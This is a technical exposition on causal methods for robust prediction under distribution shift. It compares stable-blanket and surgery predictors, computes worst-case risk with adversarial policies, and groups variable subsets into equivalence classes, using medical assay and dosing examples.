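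Ignoring the test result lowers the worst-case risk by 0.016, but raises the risk by 0.040 in a clinic that uses assay 1 for everyone. The constant prediction has the lowest worst-case risk only because ℰ contains every possible policy. An analyst who can rule out policies that strongly favour healthy patients should therefore use the test result.

In Claim 4.6, Liu and colleagues state the general result that, on this graph, some choices of P(Y) and P(X_1 | X_M, Y) make the worst-case risk higher when the predictor uses the stable variable than when it leaves it out. The assay example proves this claim, but the numbers in their appendix do not, because the appendix gives one parameter two values, 0.001 and 0.5. It also gives 994 as the expected square of a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

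### Why the minimax proof does not carry over

In their proof, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues pair each environment with a second one in which their predictor has the same error and no other predictor does better.

One can try the same comparison with the clinic where only healthy patients get assay 1. They make up 90% of its patients, so let the second clinic give assay 1 to a random 90%. In this second clinic, no predictor beats the surgery predictor. But the surgery predictor's risk falls from 0.106 in the first clinic to 0.054 in the second, because the predictor uses the choice of assay and the relation between that choice and the disease has changed. The comparison therefore shows only that every other predictor has a worst-case risk of at least 0.054, which doesn't rule out one with a worst-case risk of 0.090.

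This problem cannot arise under the graphical condition. The surgery predictor then does not use the mutable children of Y or their descendants, so its error stays the same when those children become noise.

### Choosing a subset by its training error

Subbaswamy and colleagues' search could in principle return the constant prediction, but it selects the predictor with the lowest error in the training environment. Kühne and colleagues' Example 8, which has the same graph as the assays, shows how this can select the predictor with the higher worst-case risk.

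In medical terms, let Y be the change in a patient's condition since the last visit: −1 for worse, 0 for no change and 1 for better, each with probability 1/3. Some patients get a scan (X_2 = 1), whose result X_1 is 0 if they have got worse and 1 otherwise. The others get a cheap test, whose result is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever their condition. Which test a patient gets is mutable, but the accuracy of each test is stable.

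The surgery predictor that uses the result is

f(x) = x_2 (−1 + 1.5 x_1)

After a scan, it returns −1 for patients who have got worse and 0.5 for the rest, since they are equally likely to be unchanged or better. After the cheap test, it returns 0. The stable blanket is empty, so the predictor based on it always returns 0.

| Environment | Who gets a scan | Surgery with the result | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
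| Training | 3/4 of patients who have changed, 1/4 of the others | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| New 1 | only patients who have not changed | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| New 2 | nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The search selects the surgery predictor that uses the result because its training error is 1/4, compared with 2/3 for the constant prediction. But its worst-case risk is 3/4, while the constant prediction has a risk of 2/3 in every environment. These are exact expected errors, so more training data would not change the choice. The selected predictor's training error is low because, in the training environment, scans go mostly to the patients for whom they are most useful.

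Data from several environments may not solve the problem either. In the assay example, suppose one training clinic gives assay 1 to 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones, and the other reverses these percentages. The surgery predictor that uses the result has risks of 0.048 and 0.092 in the two clinics. Its average risk of 0.070 is below the constant prediction's 0.090, so we would choose it if we selected by average error. If we selected by the largest training error, we would choose the constant prediction, because 0.092 is above 0.090. But with percentages of 70% and 30%, the risks are 0.056 and 0.084, and we would choose the predictor that uses the result under either rule, even though its worst-case risk is higher than the constant prediction's.

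Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in simulations. When the graphical condition failed, subsets with lower validation errors tended to have higher maximum errors in new environments. Selecting by validation error gave an average maximum error of 1.10, only slightly above the 1.08 for their own method, which estimates the worst-case risk. When the condition held, both methods had a maximum error of 0.93.

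### The same graph can give the opposite answer

Unlike the assay example, Kühne and colleagues' Example 7 shows that a stable variable can be worth keeping even when it violates the graphical condition. The two examples have the same three arrows but different probabilities. In Example 7, half the patients are sick. Assay 0 is always right, and assay 1 is wrong with probability p, which is below 1/2 and the same for sick and healthy patients.

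The surgery predictor that uses the result trusts assay 0 completely. On assay 1 it returns 1 − p after a positive result and p after a negative one. A correct result on assay 1 then has a squared error of p², and a wrong one has (1 − p)², so the expected error on assay 1 is

(1 − p) p² + p (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

On assay 0 the error is zero, so the risk in clinic e is

R_e(f) = P_e(X_M = 1) × p(1 − p) ≤ p(1 − p) < 1/4

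The stable blanket is empty here as well, and its predictor returns 0.5, with a risk of 0.25 in every clinic. The surgery predictor has a lower risk in every clinic, not just in the worst one. With p = 0.2, its risk is never above 0.16. The policy matters less than before because, on either assay, sick and healthy patients have the same expected error. Using the worse assay more often can raise a clinic's risk, but it makes no difference which patients get that assay.

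The lung example in which severity also worsens the side effect behaves the same way. It violates the condition, but the surgery predictor that uses the whole stable set has an error of 0.33 under any dosing policy, compared with 0.50 for the stable blanket.

In both examples, the surgery predictor that uses S has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor, stable or not, because no environment gives it a higher risk than one that assigns the mutable variables at random. In that environment it is the conditional mean given all covariates, so no other predictor has a lower risk there. In Example 7 its risk is highest when everyone gets assay 1, an assignment that does not depend on the disease, and in the lung example its risk is the same in every environment. The original assay example lacks this property, because the risk is at most 0.090 under random assignment but rises to 0.106 under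 a policy that depends on the disease.

When the graphical condition fails, whether to use the whole stable set therefore depends on the probabilities in the mechanisms, which the graph alone does not show. Kühne and colleagues prove a related result for squared error and a continuous target, namely that every graph violating the condition has some causal model in which another predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. Their construction takes a stable child of Y that descends from a mutable child, and subtracts the effects of the stable child's other parents. This leaves a noisy measurement of Y that no policy can distort, like the difference between side effect and dose in the lung example.

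Every graph also has some causal model in which the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk. Kühne and colleagues construct one by making Y an exact function of its parents, so that the stable blanket predicts Y perfectly. This case is rather artificial, but the original assay example shows that the stable blanket can also be best when Y is uncertain.

### When no predictor at all can do better

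Liu and colleagues look for the best surgery predictor. Kühne and colleagues set a harder test by comparing the stable blanket with every possible predictor, including unstable ones. They give two assumptions, either of which is enough for the stable blanket to have the lowest worst-case risk.

**Assumption A1.** For every environment e in ℰ, there is an environment e' in ℰ in which

- the stable-blanket variables have the same distribution as in e, and
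- the variables in F(Y) add no information about Y to that in the other covariates.

**Assumption A2.** The graphical condition holds, and for every environment e in ℰ there is an environment e' in ℰ in which each mutable child of Y is independent noise and all other mechanisms are the same as in e.

Their Theorem 5 states that if A1 or A2 holds, then for every predictor f,

max over e in ℰ of R_e(f) ≥ max over e in ℰ of R_e(f_SB)

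A2 implies A1. Turning the mutable children into noise cuts their links to Y, and the graphical condition ensures that Y has no other arrow into F(Y). It is therefore enough to prove the theorem under A1:

1. Take any environment e and the matching environment e'.
2. In e', the variables in F(Y) add nothing, so f_SB is the conditional mean given all covariates. Hence R_e'(f) ≥ R_e'(f_SB).
3. Y and the stable blanket have the same joint distribution in e and e', so R_e'(f_SB) = R_e(f_SB).
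4. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least R_e(f_SB). Since this holds for every e, it is at least the worst-case risk of f_SB.

This is Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' argument, except that the set of environments, ℰ, no longer depends on the chosen subset and only has to contain certain environments. If ℰ contains every environment that changes to the mutable mechanisms can produce, it includes the noise environments in A2. Under the graphical condition, the surgery predictor that uses S then has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, not just of the surgery predictors.

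The assay example violates A2 but satisfies A1. The stable blanket is empty, so the first part of A1 holds trivially. For the second part, e' can be a clinic where everyone gets assay 0. Neither the choice of assay nor the result is informative there, so no predictor can have a risk below 0.090. The constant prediction has that risk everywhere, so it has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. The scan example satisfies A1 for the same reason, since nobody gets a scan in one of its environments. A1 fails in Example 7, where both assays are informative and no policy can make the result useless.

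These assumptions require some environments in ℰ to be extreme, but not all. Kühne and colleagues consider A2 plausible when the children of a health outcome are sensor readings or questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, manipulating one does not affect the others, and all of them could become pure noise at once. It is less plausible for a drug dose that national guidelines keep within narrow limits, because the dose may then carry some information about severity in every hospital. However, Kühne and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if environments only come arbitrarily close to pure noise. This happens if the dose always reflects severity but hospitals can add unlimited unrelated variation, which can make its information about severity arbitrarily small.

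These results are weaker when some variables are hidden. Xiang's stable frontiers then take the place of the stable blanket. For any of these frontiers, a version of A1 still guarantees the lowest worst-case risk, but Kühne and colleagues leave open whether a version of A2 does too.

### Best among surgery predictors and best among all predictors

The best surgery predictor is not always the best predictor overall. The two have coincided in the examples so far, but they differ after a small change to the assays. Suppose half the patients are sick and each assay makes only one kind of mistake. Assay 1 is positive in every sick patient and in half the healthy ones. Assay 0 is positive in half the sick patients and in none of the healthy ones. The graph is the same as before, and ℰ again contains every policy.

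| Assay and result | Surgery with the result | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Assay 1, positive | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Assay 1, negative | 0 | 0 |
| Assay 0, positive | 1 | 1 |
| Assay 0, negative | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Risk if the choice of assay is random | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The only other surgery predictor always returns 0.5 and has a risk of 0.25. Using the whole stable set is therefore the right answer to Liu and colleagues' question. However, the predictor that uses the whole set has a higher risk, 0.22, in a clinic that gives assay 0 to the sick and assay 1 to the healthy, because each patient then gets the assay that can give a wrong result for them.

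The adjusted predictor moves the two uncertain values closer to one half. It is the conditional mean for a clinic that gives assay 1 to 41% of sick patients and 59% of healthy ones, so no predictor has a lower risk in that clinic. Its risk is the same in every other clinic, because its expected error is about 0.17 for both sick and healthy patients on either assay. It therefore has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor. It assumes the policy that makes prediction hardest, whereas surgery assumes that assay choice does not depend on the disease. Both predictors are fixed functions of the same two covariates, so they are equally stable, but a search over subsets of S would never find the adjusted one.

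In the hospitals that recorded prescriptions but not severity, surgery was the best of all continuous predictors because its predictions did not depend on the mutable variable. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove the same for cases where the formula using the whole stable set reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution, as it does under the graphical condition. Neither result covers the assays, where the meaning of a positive test depends on which assay was used.

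## How can the worst-case risk of a predictor be computed from training data?

In the assay example, finding the worst clinic was easy because every probability was known. But an analyst with data from a few hospitals has to work out how a predictor would do in a hospital that nobody has observed. Liu and colleagues show that this is possible if the mutable mechanisms can change in any way. The analyst can learn the stable mechanisms from the training data, then search computationally for the mutable mechanisms that give the predictor its highest risk when combined with the stable ones.

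### Letting an adversary set the mutable variables

Imagine an adversary who knows the predictor and wants its error to be as large as possible. The adversary cannot alter the mechanisms of Y or the stable variables, but can set each mutable variable for each patient after looking at that variable's parents. A rule of this kind is a function h:

X_M = h(PA(X_M))

Let P_h be the distribution that results from the rule h. Theorem 4.8 of Liu and colleagues states that for every subset S' of the stable variables,

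max over e in ℰ of R_e(f_S') = max over h of E_h[(Y − f_S'(X))²]

where E_h is the average under P_h. The left side covers all environments, including those where the mutable variables are partly random. The right side covers only fixed rules, so the theorem replaces a search over probability distributions with a search over functions.

To see why fixed rules are enough, take a single mutable variable. Let ℓ(x_M, pa) be the expected squared error for patients whose parent values are pa when the mutable variable is set to x_M. The risk in environment e is then

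R_e(f) = Σ_pa P(pa) Σ_x_M P^e(x_M | pa) ℓ(x_M, pa)

Only the mutable mechanism P^e(x_M | pa) differs between environments. The risk is linear in this mechanism because the inner sum is an average weighted by its probabilities. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary maximises the risk by putting all the probability, for each pa, on the value of x_M with the largest ℓ, and gains nothing by randomising.

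With several mutable variables, the risk is linear in each mechanism when the others are held constant, so we can replace the mechanisms with fixed rules one at a time without lowering the risk. But finding the rules that give the highest risk may require changing several at once. Suppose a predictor has a risk of 1 when two mutable variables both equal 1, 0.5 when both equal 0, and 0 when they differ. A search that starts with both variables at 0 and changes one rule at a time would stop at 0.5, because changing either variable alone lowers the risk to 0.

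The worst-case risk also has to be finite. If a predictor adds a third of a drug dose to its estimate, an adversary who sets the dose can make the error arbitrarily large. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all the equations are bounded.

### The adversary in the assay example

The choice of assay has one parent, the disease, so the adversary needs only four expected squared errors for the surgery predictor that uses the test result.

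| Patient | On assay 1 | On assay 0 | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.25 | 0.81 | assay 0 |
| Healthy | 0.028 | 0.01 | assay 1 |

This gives the same worst-case risk as before:

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.106

The same four numbers give the risk under any policy. If q_1 is the share of sick patients who get assay 1 and q_0 the share of healthy ones,

R_e(f) = 0.090 − 0.056 q_1 + 0.016 q_0

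This is highest when q_1 = 0 and q_0 = 1. The constant prediction keeps its risk of 0.090 whatever the adversary does.

Earlier, comparing the two predictors' errors in clinics with percentages of 70% and 30% led to the wrong choice. Data from either clinic would be enough to calculate 0.106, because each has sick and healthy patients on both assays.

Choosing separately for each combination of parent values also reduces computation. Ten yes-or-no parents have 1,024 combinations of values, so a yes-or-no variable has 2^1024 possible rules, but the adversary only has to compare two errors for each combination.

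### Estimating the worst case from data

With continuous variables one cannot list the combinations, so Liu and colleagues use a neural network for h. The procedure is as follows:

1. Use the training environments to find the mutable variables, their parents and descendants, and the parents of those descendants.
2. Fit an equation that predicts each descendant from its parents.
3. Fit the surgery predictor for a subset S' of the stable variables.
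4. Replace each patient's mutable variables with the output of h, and regenerate the descendants from the fitted equations.
5. Calculate the average squared error in these simulated data, adjust h to increase it, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until it stops rising.
6. Do the same for other subsets, and choose the one with the smallest maximum.

The number of subsets doubles with each additional stable variable, so step 6 can take very long.

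Step 5 uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights in the direction that raises the error fastest. For a yes-or-no variable, the network can return a probability. In the assay example, lowering q_1 or raising q_0 always increases the risk, so the search would reach the worst policy from any starting point.

Step 1 uses differences between environments to find the directions of arrows. It adds the environment to the graph as an extra variable with an arrow into each mutable variable. If a mutable variable has an arrow to a stable one, the mutable variable is the middle of a chain, and conditioning on it blocks the environment's influence along that path. If the arrow runs from the stable variable to the mutable one, the mutable variable is a collider, and conditioning on it makes the environment and the stable variable dependent. For example, the disease is equally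 common in the two clinics that gave assay 1 to 80% and 20% of their sick patients, but among patients on assay 1 its frequency is 0.31 in one clinic and 0.03 in the other. The choice of assay is therefore a collider, and the arrow runs from the disease to the assay.

This test does not work for two adjacent mutable variables, because the environment affects both directly. For such pairs, Liu and colleagues compare the two possible causal directions between them and choose the one in which the changes in the two mechanisms look less dependent on each other. This choice relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

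They tested the procedure on simulated data from 20 environments, using ten for training and ten for testing. When the graphical condition failed, subsets with a lower estimated worst-case risk tended to have a lower maximum error in the test environments, and the subset with the lowest estimate had the lowest maximum error. Ten random environments are unlikely to include the worst possible one, so these results support the ranking of the subsets more than the estimated values.

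### How the estimate can be wrong

The estimate depends on several assumptions, and the assays show how much each can matter.

**The procedure assumes that every mutable mechanism varies in training.** Suppose instead that all the training clinics give assay 1 to 90% of sick patients and half of healthy ones. The procedure then treats the choice of assay as stable, so the adversary has nothing to change and surgery has nothing to remove. With all the covariates, surgery therefore gives the ordinary predictor. This predictor's estimated worst-case risk is 0.042, the same as its risk in the training clinics, but its risk would be 0.137 in a clinic that gave assay 1 only to healthy patients.

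**No hidden variable influences two recorded ones.** Suppose all false positives on assay 1 come from a second, unrecorded illness that one in nine healthy patients has. If a clinic's staff notice its symptoms and use assay 1 for exactly these patients and assay 0 for everyone else, the risk is 0.114. The adversary cannot find this policy, because a rule h can use only recorded parents.

**Faithfulness holds.** In the earlier example, a drug's direct effect on blood pressure cancels its effect through a side effect. The dose and blood pressure therefore appear independent in a test, so the analyst leaves out the direct arrow. When the adversary raises the dose, the simulation wrongly lowers blood pressure because it includes only the path through the side effect. Exact cancellation is rare, but a test can also miss a weak dependence in a small sample.

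The calculation assumes that **the graph is correct and the same everywhere**. If some clinics store samples badly and assay 1 gives false positives in a third of healthy patients there, the worst-case risk of the same predictor is 0.156. The calculation cannot reveal this because it assumes that the assay's chemistry is the same in every clinic.

**The data cover the cases that the adversary chooses.** These cases are often rare in training. If a clinic gives assay 1 to 20% of healthy patients, a sample of 1,000 patients includes about 180 healthy patients on assay 1, of whom 20 test positive. For a fixed predictor, the estimate of 0.106 then has a standard error of about 0.005. If only 2% of healthy patients get assay 1, the standard error is 0.017, as large as the difference between the two predictors.

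Even if all these assumptions hold, the search may fail to find the maximum. No rule h gives a risk above the worst-case risk, so a search that stops before the maximum understates the worst-case risk. In the assay example, a search that stopped at q_1 = 0.3 and q_0 = 0.7 would return 0.084. This is below the constant prediction's 0.090, so the analyst would choose the wrong predictor. Starting the search from several rules and keeping the largest result reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

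Errors in the fitted equations can have the opposite effect. The adversary looks for large prediction errors on the simulated data, and some of these may occur only because an equation extrapolates badly.

### Limiting the adversary to plausible changes

The theorem also assumes that ℰ contains every possible policy. Otherwise, the adversary's result is only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example much like the assays, in which doctors order a laboratory test more often for sick patients. Without limits on how test ordering can change, the worst case is that every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does, which they call implausible.

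They therefore describe changes in a mechanism with a few parameters and limit their size. For a yes-or-no variable, the parameters are changes in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). For example, one parameter could change the testing rate for everyone, or two could change it separately for sick and healthy patients.

The table applies this to the surgery predictor that uses the test result. The training clinic gives assay 1 to 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones. In a new clinic, each group's odds of getting assay 1 can differ from those in the training clinic by at most the factor in the first column, in either direction.

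| Largest change in odds | Sick on assay 1, worst case | Healthy on assay 1, worst case | Worst-case risk | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 20% | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 2 times | 67% | 33% | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 5 times | 44% | 56% | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| 14 times | 22% | 78% | 0.090 | 0.103 |
| no limit | 0% | 100% | 0.106 | no maximum |

The constant prediction has a risk of 0.090, so the test result is worth using unless the odds can change by a factor of more than 14. Doctors may be able to judge whether such a change is plausible.

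Reweighting the training data is one way to estimate the risk after a given change. Suppose a clinic gives assay 1 to 40% of sick patients, instead of the 80% in the training data. Sick patients in the training data then get a weight of 0.5 if they had assay 1 and 3 if they had assay 0. This requires a model of only the mechanism that changes, so there is no need to regenerate the changed variable's descendants. However, a large change gives a few patients very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. Finding the worst change by reweighting is also a hard optimisation problem in general.

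Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk by a quadratic function of the parameters δ:

R_δ(f) ≈ R_0(f) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

Here R_0 is the training risk, the vector g contains its slopes and the matrix H contains its curvatures. We can estimate all three as averages over the training data. For example, the slope for the log-odds of assay 1 among healthy patients depends on how much the squared error and the choice of assay vary together within that group. Fast algorithms can maximize a quadratic function of δ when a single quadratic constraint limits the size of δ. The last column of the table shows that the approximation is good for small changes but poor for large ones.

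Thams and colleagues tested both methods on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The quadratic method found changes that lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for a direct search using weights. It took 0.01 seconds, while the direct search took 2.14. The direct search also overstated the damage, estimating an accuracy of 82.1% under the changes it found when the true figure was 88.9%. Thams and colleagues suggest that it tended to select changes for which its estimates were noisy.

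The method also describes the worst case in terms people can check. In one typical run, for example, the share of older women who are bald rose from 5% to 11%. But Thams and colleagues warn that the estimated worst case will be too optimistic if the analyst leaves out an important change.

### When the training data do not determine the worst case

So far, the training data have been enough to determine the error under each possible change. With hidden variables, even unlimited data may not be enough, because several causal models can fit the data equally well and imply different worst cases. A cautious analyst can then take the maximum error over these models as well as over the possible changes.

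Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) compute this risk for linear models in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. Suppose, for example, that a blood marker X has variance 1, and that regressing disease severity Y on X gives a slope of 0.5 and a residual variance of 1. Unrecorded differences in diet affect both variables, so the marker's own effect on severity, b, could be 1, 0 or −1, among other values, with diet accounting for the rest of the relation. If the marker has the same distribution in every training hospital, the data cannot determine b. Suppose the analyst knows only that b lies between −C and C.

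In a new hospital, a food supplement shifts the marker by an amount unrelated to diet, with mean square γ. All variables have mean zero apart from the shift. A predictor wX has risk

1 + (0.5 − w)² + γ(b − w)²

and taking the worst possible b gives

1 + (0.5 − w)² + γ(C + |w|)²

For C = 1, the worst-case risks are as follows.

| Mean square shift, γ | Best weight w | Best predictor | Ordinary regression, w = 0.5 | Ignoring the marker, w = 0 |
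|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.13 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

As the possible shift grows, the best predictor relies less on the marker and eventually ignores it. The general result of Kostin and colleagues has the same form. Training data determine the causal effects only in the directions in which the covariates shifted during training. When large shifts are possible in any other direction, the best predictor ignores that direction. Without the bound C, the worst-case risk would be infinite.

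A further test used gene-activity data to predict the activity of each of 28 genes from that of three others. The training data for each model came from ordinary cells and cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. Existing methods that protect against shifts seen in training did best when the test cells had the same gene suppressed. When some of the test cells had a different gene suppressed, these methods did worse than ordinary regression, and the predictor designed for shifts in unseen directions did better than both. This result is encouraging because gene activity may not follow the linear model used to derive the method.

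*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) does not assume linearity. Its method takes a causal graph, which may include hidden common causes, and a list of the mechanisms that the new environment shares with each training environment. It searches for the largest error in the new environment that is compatible with the graph, the list and the training data.

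In one example, X and Y are yes-or-no variables, X influences Y, and a hidden variable influences both. The new environment has the same mechanism for Y as the first training environment and the same mechanism for X as the second. The predictor predicts that Y is the opposite of X, and is wrong about 10% of the time in the first training environment and 5% in the second.

To find the worst case, we sort cases into four types by how Y responds to X: Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The new environment shares the mechanism of Y with the first environment, so each type is as common in one as in the other. It shares the mechanism of X with the second environment, so X is 0 in 86% of cases in both. But the hidden variable can link the types to X differently in each environment.

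In the first environment, X = 1 and Y = 0 in 72% of cases. These cases could all be of the type "always 0", and in the new environment they could all have X = 0. The predictor returns 1 when X = 0, so it would be wrong on all of them. The same reasoning for the other cases gives a largest possible error of 96%. Without the hidden variable, P(Y | X) would be the same as in the first environment and the error would be 19%. A predictor can therefore do well in both training environments and have almost no guarantee in a third.

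Sorting by type becomes impossible when Y has many parents, since ten yes-or-no parents allow 2^1024 types. Jalaldoust and colleagues instead represent the mechanisms with neural networks, using the same network wherever two environments share a mechanism, and maximise the error by gradient methods. If the search misses the maximum, it understates the worst case, as with Liu and colleagues' adversary.

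### Synthetic environments from a single dataset

All these methods need a causal model or data from several environments. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) creates artificial environments from a single dataset by reweighting it according to the predictions.

Suppose a predictor's mean squared error is 1 among the half of patients with low predictions and 3 among the half with high predictions. Its risk is 2 in the training data, but 3 in a hospital where all patients have high predictions. A predictor with an error of 2 in both halves would have the same risk in both places. The true causal function has equal error in both halves if Y equals a function of its causes plus independent noise, because its only error is then the noise.

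Yang and colleagues measure how far a predictor f departs from this property. For each threshold s, they compare the squared error from predictions up to s with what it would be if errors were equally large at every prediction level:

D(s) = E[(Y − f(X))² · 1{f(X) ≤ s}] − R(f) P(f(X) ≤ s)

1{f(X) ≤ s} is 1 when the prediction is at most s, and 0 otherwise. In the example, a threshold between the two halves gives 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. The method minimises the risk plus λ times the average of D(s)² over the distribution of predictions. Yang and colleagues prove that this sum equals a worst-case risk over reweighted versions of the data, minus a penalty for large changes in the weights. A larger λ lowers this penalty. Some weights may be negative, and the sum is then an upper bound on the corresponding quantity for genuine environments.

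This guarantee covers a much narrower range of changes than Liu and colleagues' adversary can make. Reweighting changes how common each prediction is but leaves P(Y | X) as it was. In the assay example, it could change how many patients have a prediction of 0.5 but not the share of them who are sick, whereas in the worst clinic none of them are sick.

A very large λ can give wider protection. The method then selects the lowest-risk predictor among those whose errors are equally large at every prediction level. Under a further condition, which a single dataset is not enough to test, this predictor is the causal function. In a simulation with one cause and one effect of Y, ordinary regression had an error of 2.86 under the training conditions and up to 13.86 when the mechanism of the effect changed. With a large λ, the error was about 4.0 in every case.

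That simulation deliberately used noise with two separate peaks. If all the variables are jointly normal, ordinary regression's errors are already equally large at every prediction level, so the penalty changes nothing. With normal noise in the lung example, the method would still use the drug dose, and its error would still rise from 0.33 to 0.78 when doctors stopped adjusting the dose to severity.

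The results were also less clear in a non-linear simulation, where the causal function has an error of 1 in every environment. At λ = 5,000, the error under the largest change fell from 5.01 to 2.30, but the error without any change rose from 0.50 to 1.46. Both errors were higher at λ = 10,000. The theory gives the rate at which λ should grow with the sample size, but not which value to use for a given dataset.

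## How can the best subset be found without checking every one?

Running the adversary's search on every subset of the stable variables soon takes too long, since ten variables have about a thousand subsets and 25 have 33.6 million (2^25). In Liu and colleagues' study of Alzheimer's disease, each subset took about six seconds, and they estimated that checking 2^25 subsets would take 6.4 years. Many subsets give exactly the same predictor, so they only had to check 25,307, which took 42 hours.

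### Subsets that give the same predictor

Two subsets S' and S'' are equivalent if some set T, contained in both, d-separates Y from all the other variables in S' and S''. Once T is known, those other variables give no further information about Y. We check d-separation in the causal graph with the mutable variables deleted. We can delete them because surgery treats them as set from outside, so no arrows point into them. They therefore cannot be colliders, and conditioning on their values blocks every path through them.

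If S' and S'' are equivalent,

E[Y | x_S', do(x_M)] = E[Y | x_T, do(x_M)] = E[Y | x_S'', do(x_M)]

Both subsets therefore have the same risk in every environment, and the analyst only needs to check one.

In the lung example where severity also worsens the side effect, the stable variables are the blood marker X_2, the genetic score X_3 and the side effect X_5. Deleting exposure and dose leaves the arrows Y → X_2, X_3 → X_2 and Y → X_5. The genetic score is unrelated to severity unless we condition on the blood marker, which is a collider. So {X_5} and {X_3, X_5} are equivalent, with T = {X_5}, but {X_2} and {X_2, X_3} are not equivalent to each other. The eight subsets fall into six classes.

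| Equivalent subsets | Error of the surgery predictor |
|---|---|
| the empty set, {X_3} | 1.00 |
| {X_2} | 0.67 |
| {X_2, X_3} | 0.50 |
| {X_5}, {X_3, X_5} | 0.50 |
| {X_2, X_5} | 0.40 |
| {X_2, X_3, X_5} | 0.33 |

Equivalent subsets always have the same risk, but the converse is not true. Two of the classes have an error of 0.50, although their predictors differ.

With finite data, equivalent subsets can give slightly different fitted predictors. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the variation in maximum error within classes of equivalent subsets was less than 1% of the variation between classes.

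### Finding the classes

Comparing every pair of subsets would take even longer than checking every subset. Liu and colleagues instead build the classes recursively, starting from the variables next to Y:

1. Delete the mutable variables and find the neighbours of Y, meaning its parents and children in the remaining graph.
2. Go through every way of choosing which neighbours to keep. Condition on those and treat the other neighbours as hidden.
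3. For each choice, draw a new graph of Y and the variables not yet considered. Connect two of them if they stay dependent whichever others one conditions on.
4. Repeat from the neighbours of Y in the new graph. When Y has no neighbours, all subsets of the variables that are left belong to one class.

No set of variables can separate Y from one of its neighbours, so two subsets that contain different neighbours of Y are never equivalent. Step 2 therefore has to treat each choice of neighbours separately.

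In the lung example, the neighbours of Y are X_2 and X_5. We can keep each one or treat it as hidden, which gives four choices. In the two choices that keep X_2, conditioning on this collider makes X_3 a neighbour of Y in the new graph. We can then keep X_3 or leave it out, so each choice gives two classes. In the two choices that treat X_2 as hidden, X_2 blocks the path to X_3, so each gives only one class. The total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 classes. In a larger example by Liu and colleagues, with five stable variables, the algorithm finds 11 classes among 32 subsets.

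The new graphs have to represent hidden and conditioned-on variables, which an ordinary causal graph cannot do. The algorithm therefore uses maximal ancestral graphs, which have extra types of edge for these cases.

Subsets can be grouped into equivalence classes without knowing the direction of every arrow in the graph. Graphs that imply the same independences, such as a chain and a fork, are Markov equivalent. Whether two subsets are equivalent depends only on d-separation, so any graph that is Markov equivalent to the true one gives the same classes.

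A missing arrow is more serious. Suppose a small study fails to detect that the genetic score influences the blood marker. The algorithm then treats {X_2, X_5} and {X_2, X_3, X_5} as equivalent. If the analyst checks only the smaller set, the lowest error the search can find is 0.40 instead of 0.33. An extra arrow can only make the search longer, because Liu and colleagues prove that adding an arrow never merges classes.

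### When the number of classes stays small

How much checking this saves depends on the shape of the graph. Suppose the stable variables form a single chain that starts at Y. Leaving out a collider disconnects Y from the variables after it, and so does keeping any other variable. Only the opposite choice at each variable leads to further classes, so a chain of d variables has d + 1 classes.

At the other extreme, every variable is a neighbour of Y. No two subsets are then equivalent, and the algorithm saves nothing.

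| Arrangement of 25 stable variables | Classes |
|---|---|
| One chain starting at Y | 26 |
| A ring that passes through Y | 326 |
| Five separate chains of five, all starting at Y | 7,776 |
| All 25 are neighbours of Y | 33,554,432 |

Separate chains multiply the number of classes, because any choice on one chain can go with any choice on another. Five chains of five variables each give 6^5 = 7,776 classes. Branches have a similar effect, and in a tree the number of classes grows exponentially with the number of end points.

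Liu and colleagues' general result concerns graphs in which the variables with at most two neighbours form only a few chains. For these graphs, the number of classes grows polynomially with d if and only if the number of variables with more than two neighbours grows no faster than the logarithm of d. Doubling d therefore allows only a fixed number of additional variables with more than two neighbours. The result requires few chains because, when all 25 variables are attached only to Y, there are 2^25 classes even though none of the variables has more than two neighbours.

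Finding the classes adds little computation. Each call of the algorithm that doesn't end in a class leads to at least two further calls, so the total number of calls is less than twice the number of classes. Liu and colleagues' procedure first tests the graphical condition and skips the search if it holds. In the Alzheimer's data the condition didn't hold, so they had to search.

The estimate of 6.4 years may be too high. The study used 22 brain regions and what appear to be three other covariates, and found that three of the regions were mutable. That would leave 22 stable variables and 4.2 million subsets, and checking them all would take about ten months at the same speed. The saving would still be large, but the factor would be about 170 rather than 1,300.

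### Why no fast method works for every problem

Without a causal graph, the search for invariant subsets is hard in a much stronger sense. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied a seemingly easy case in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. It has two environments, all the models are linear, and the exact variances and covariances are known, so there is no sampling error. They asked whether any non-empty set of covariates has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in both environments.

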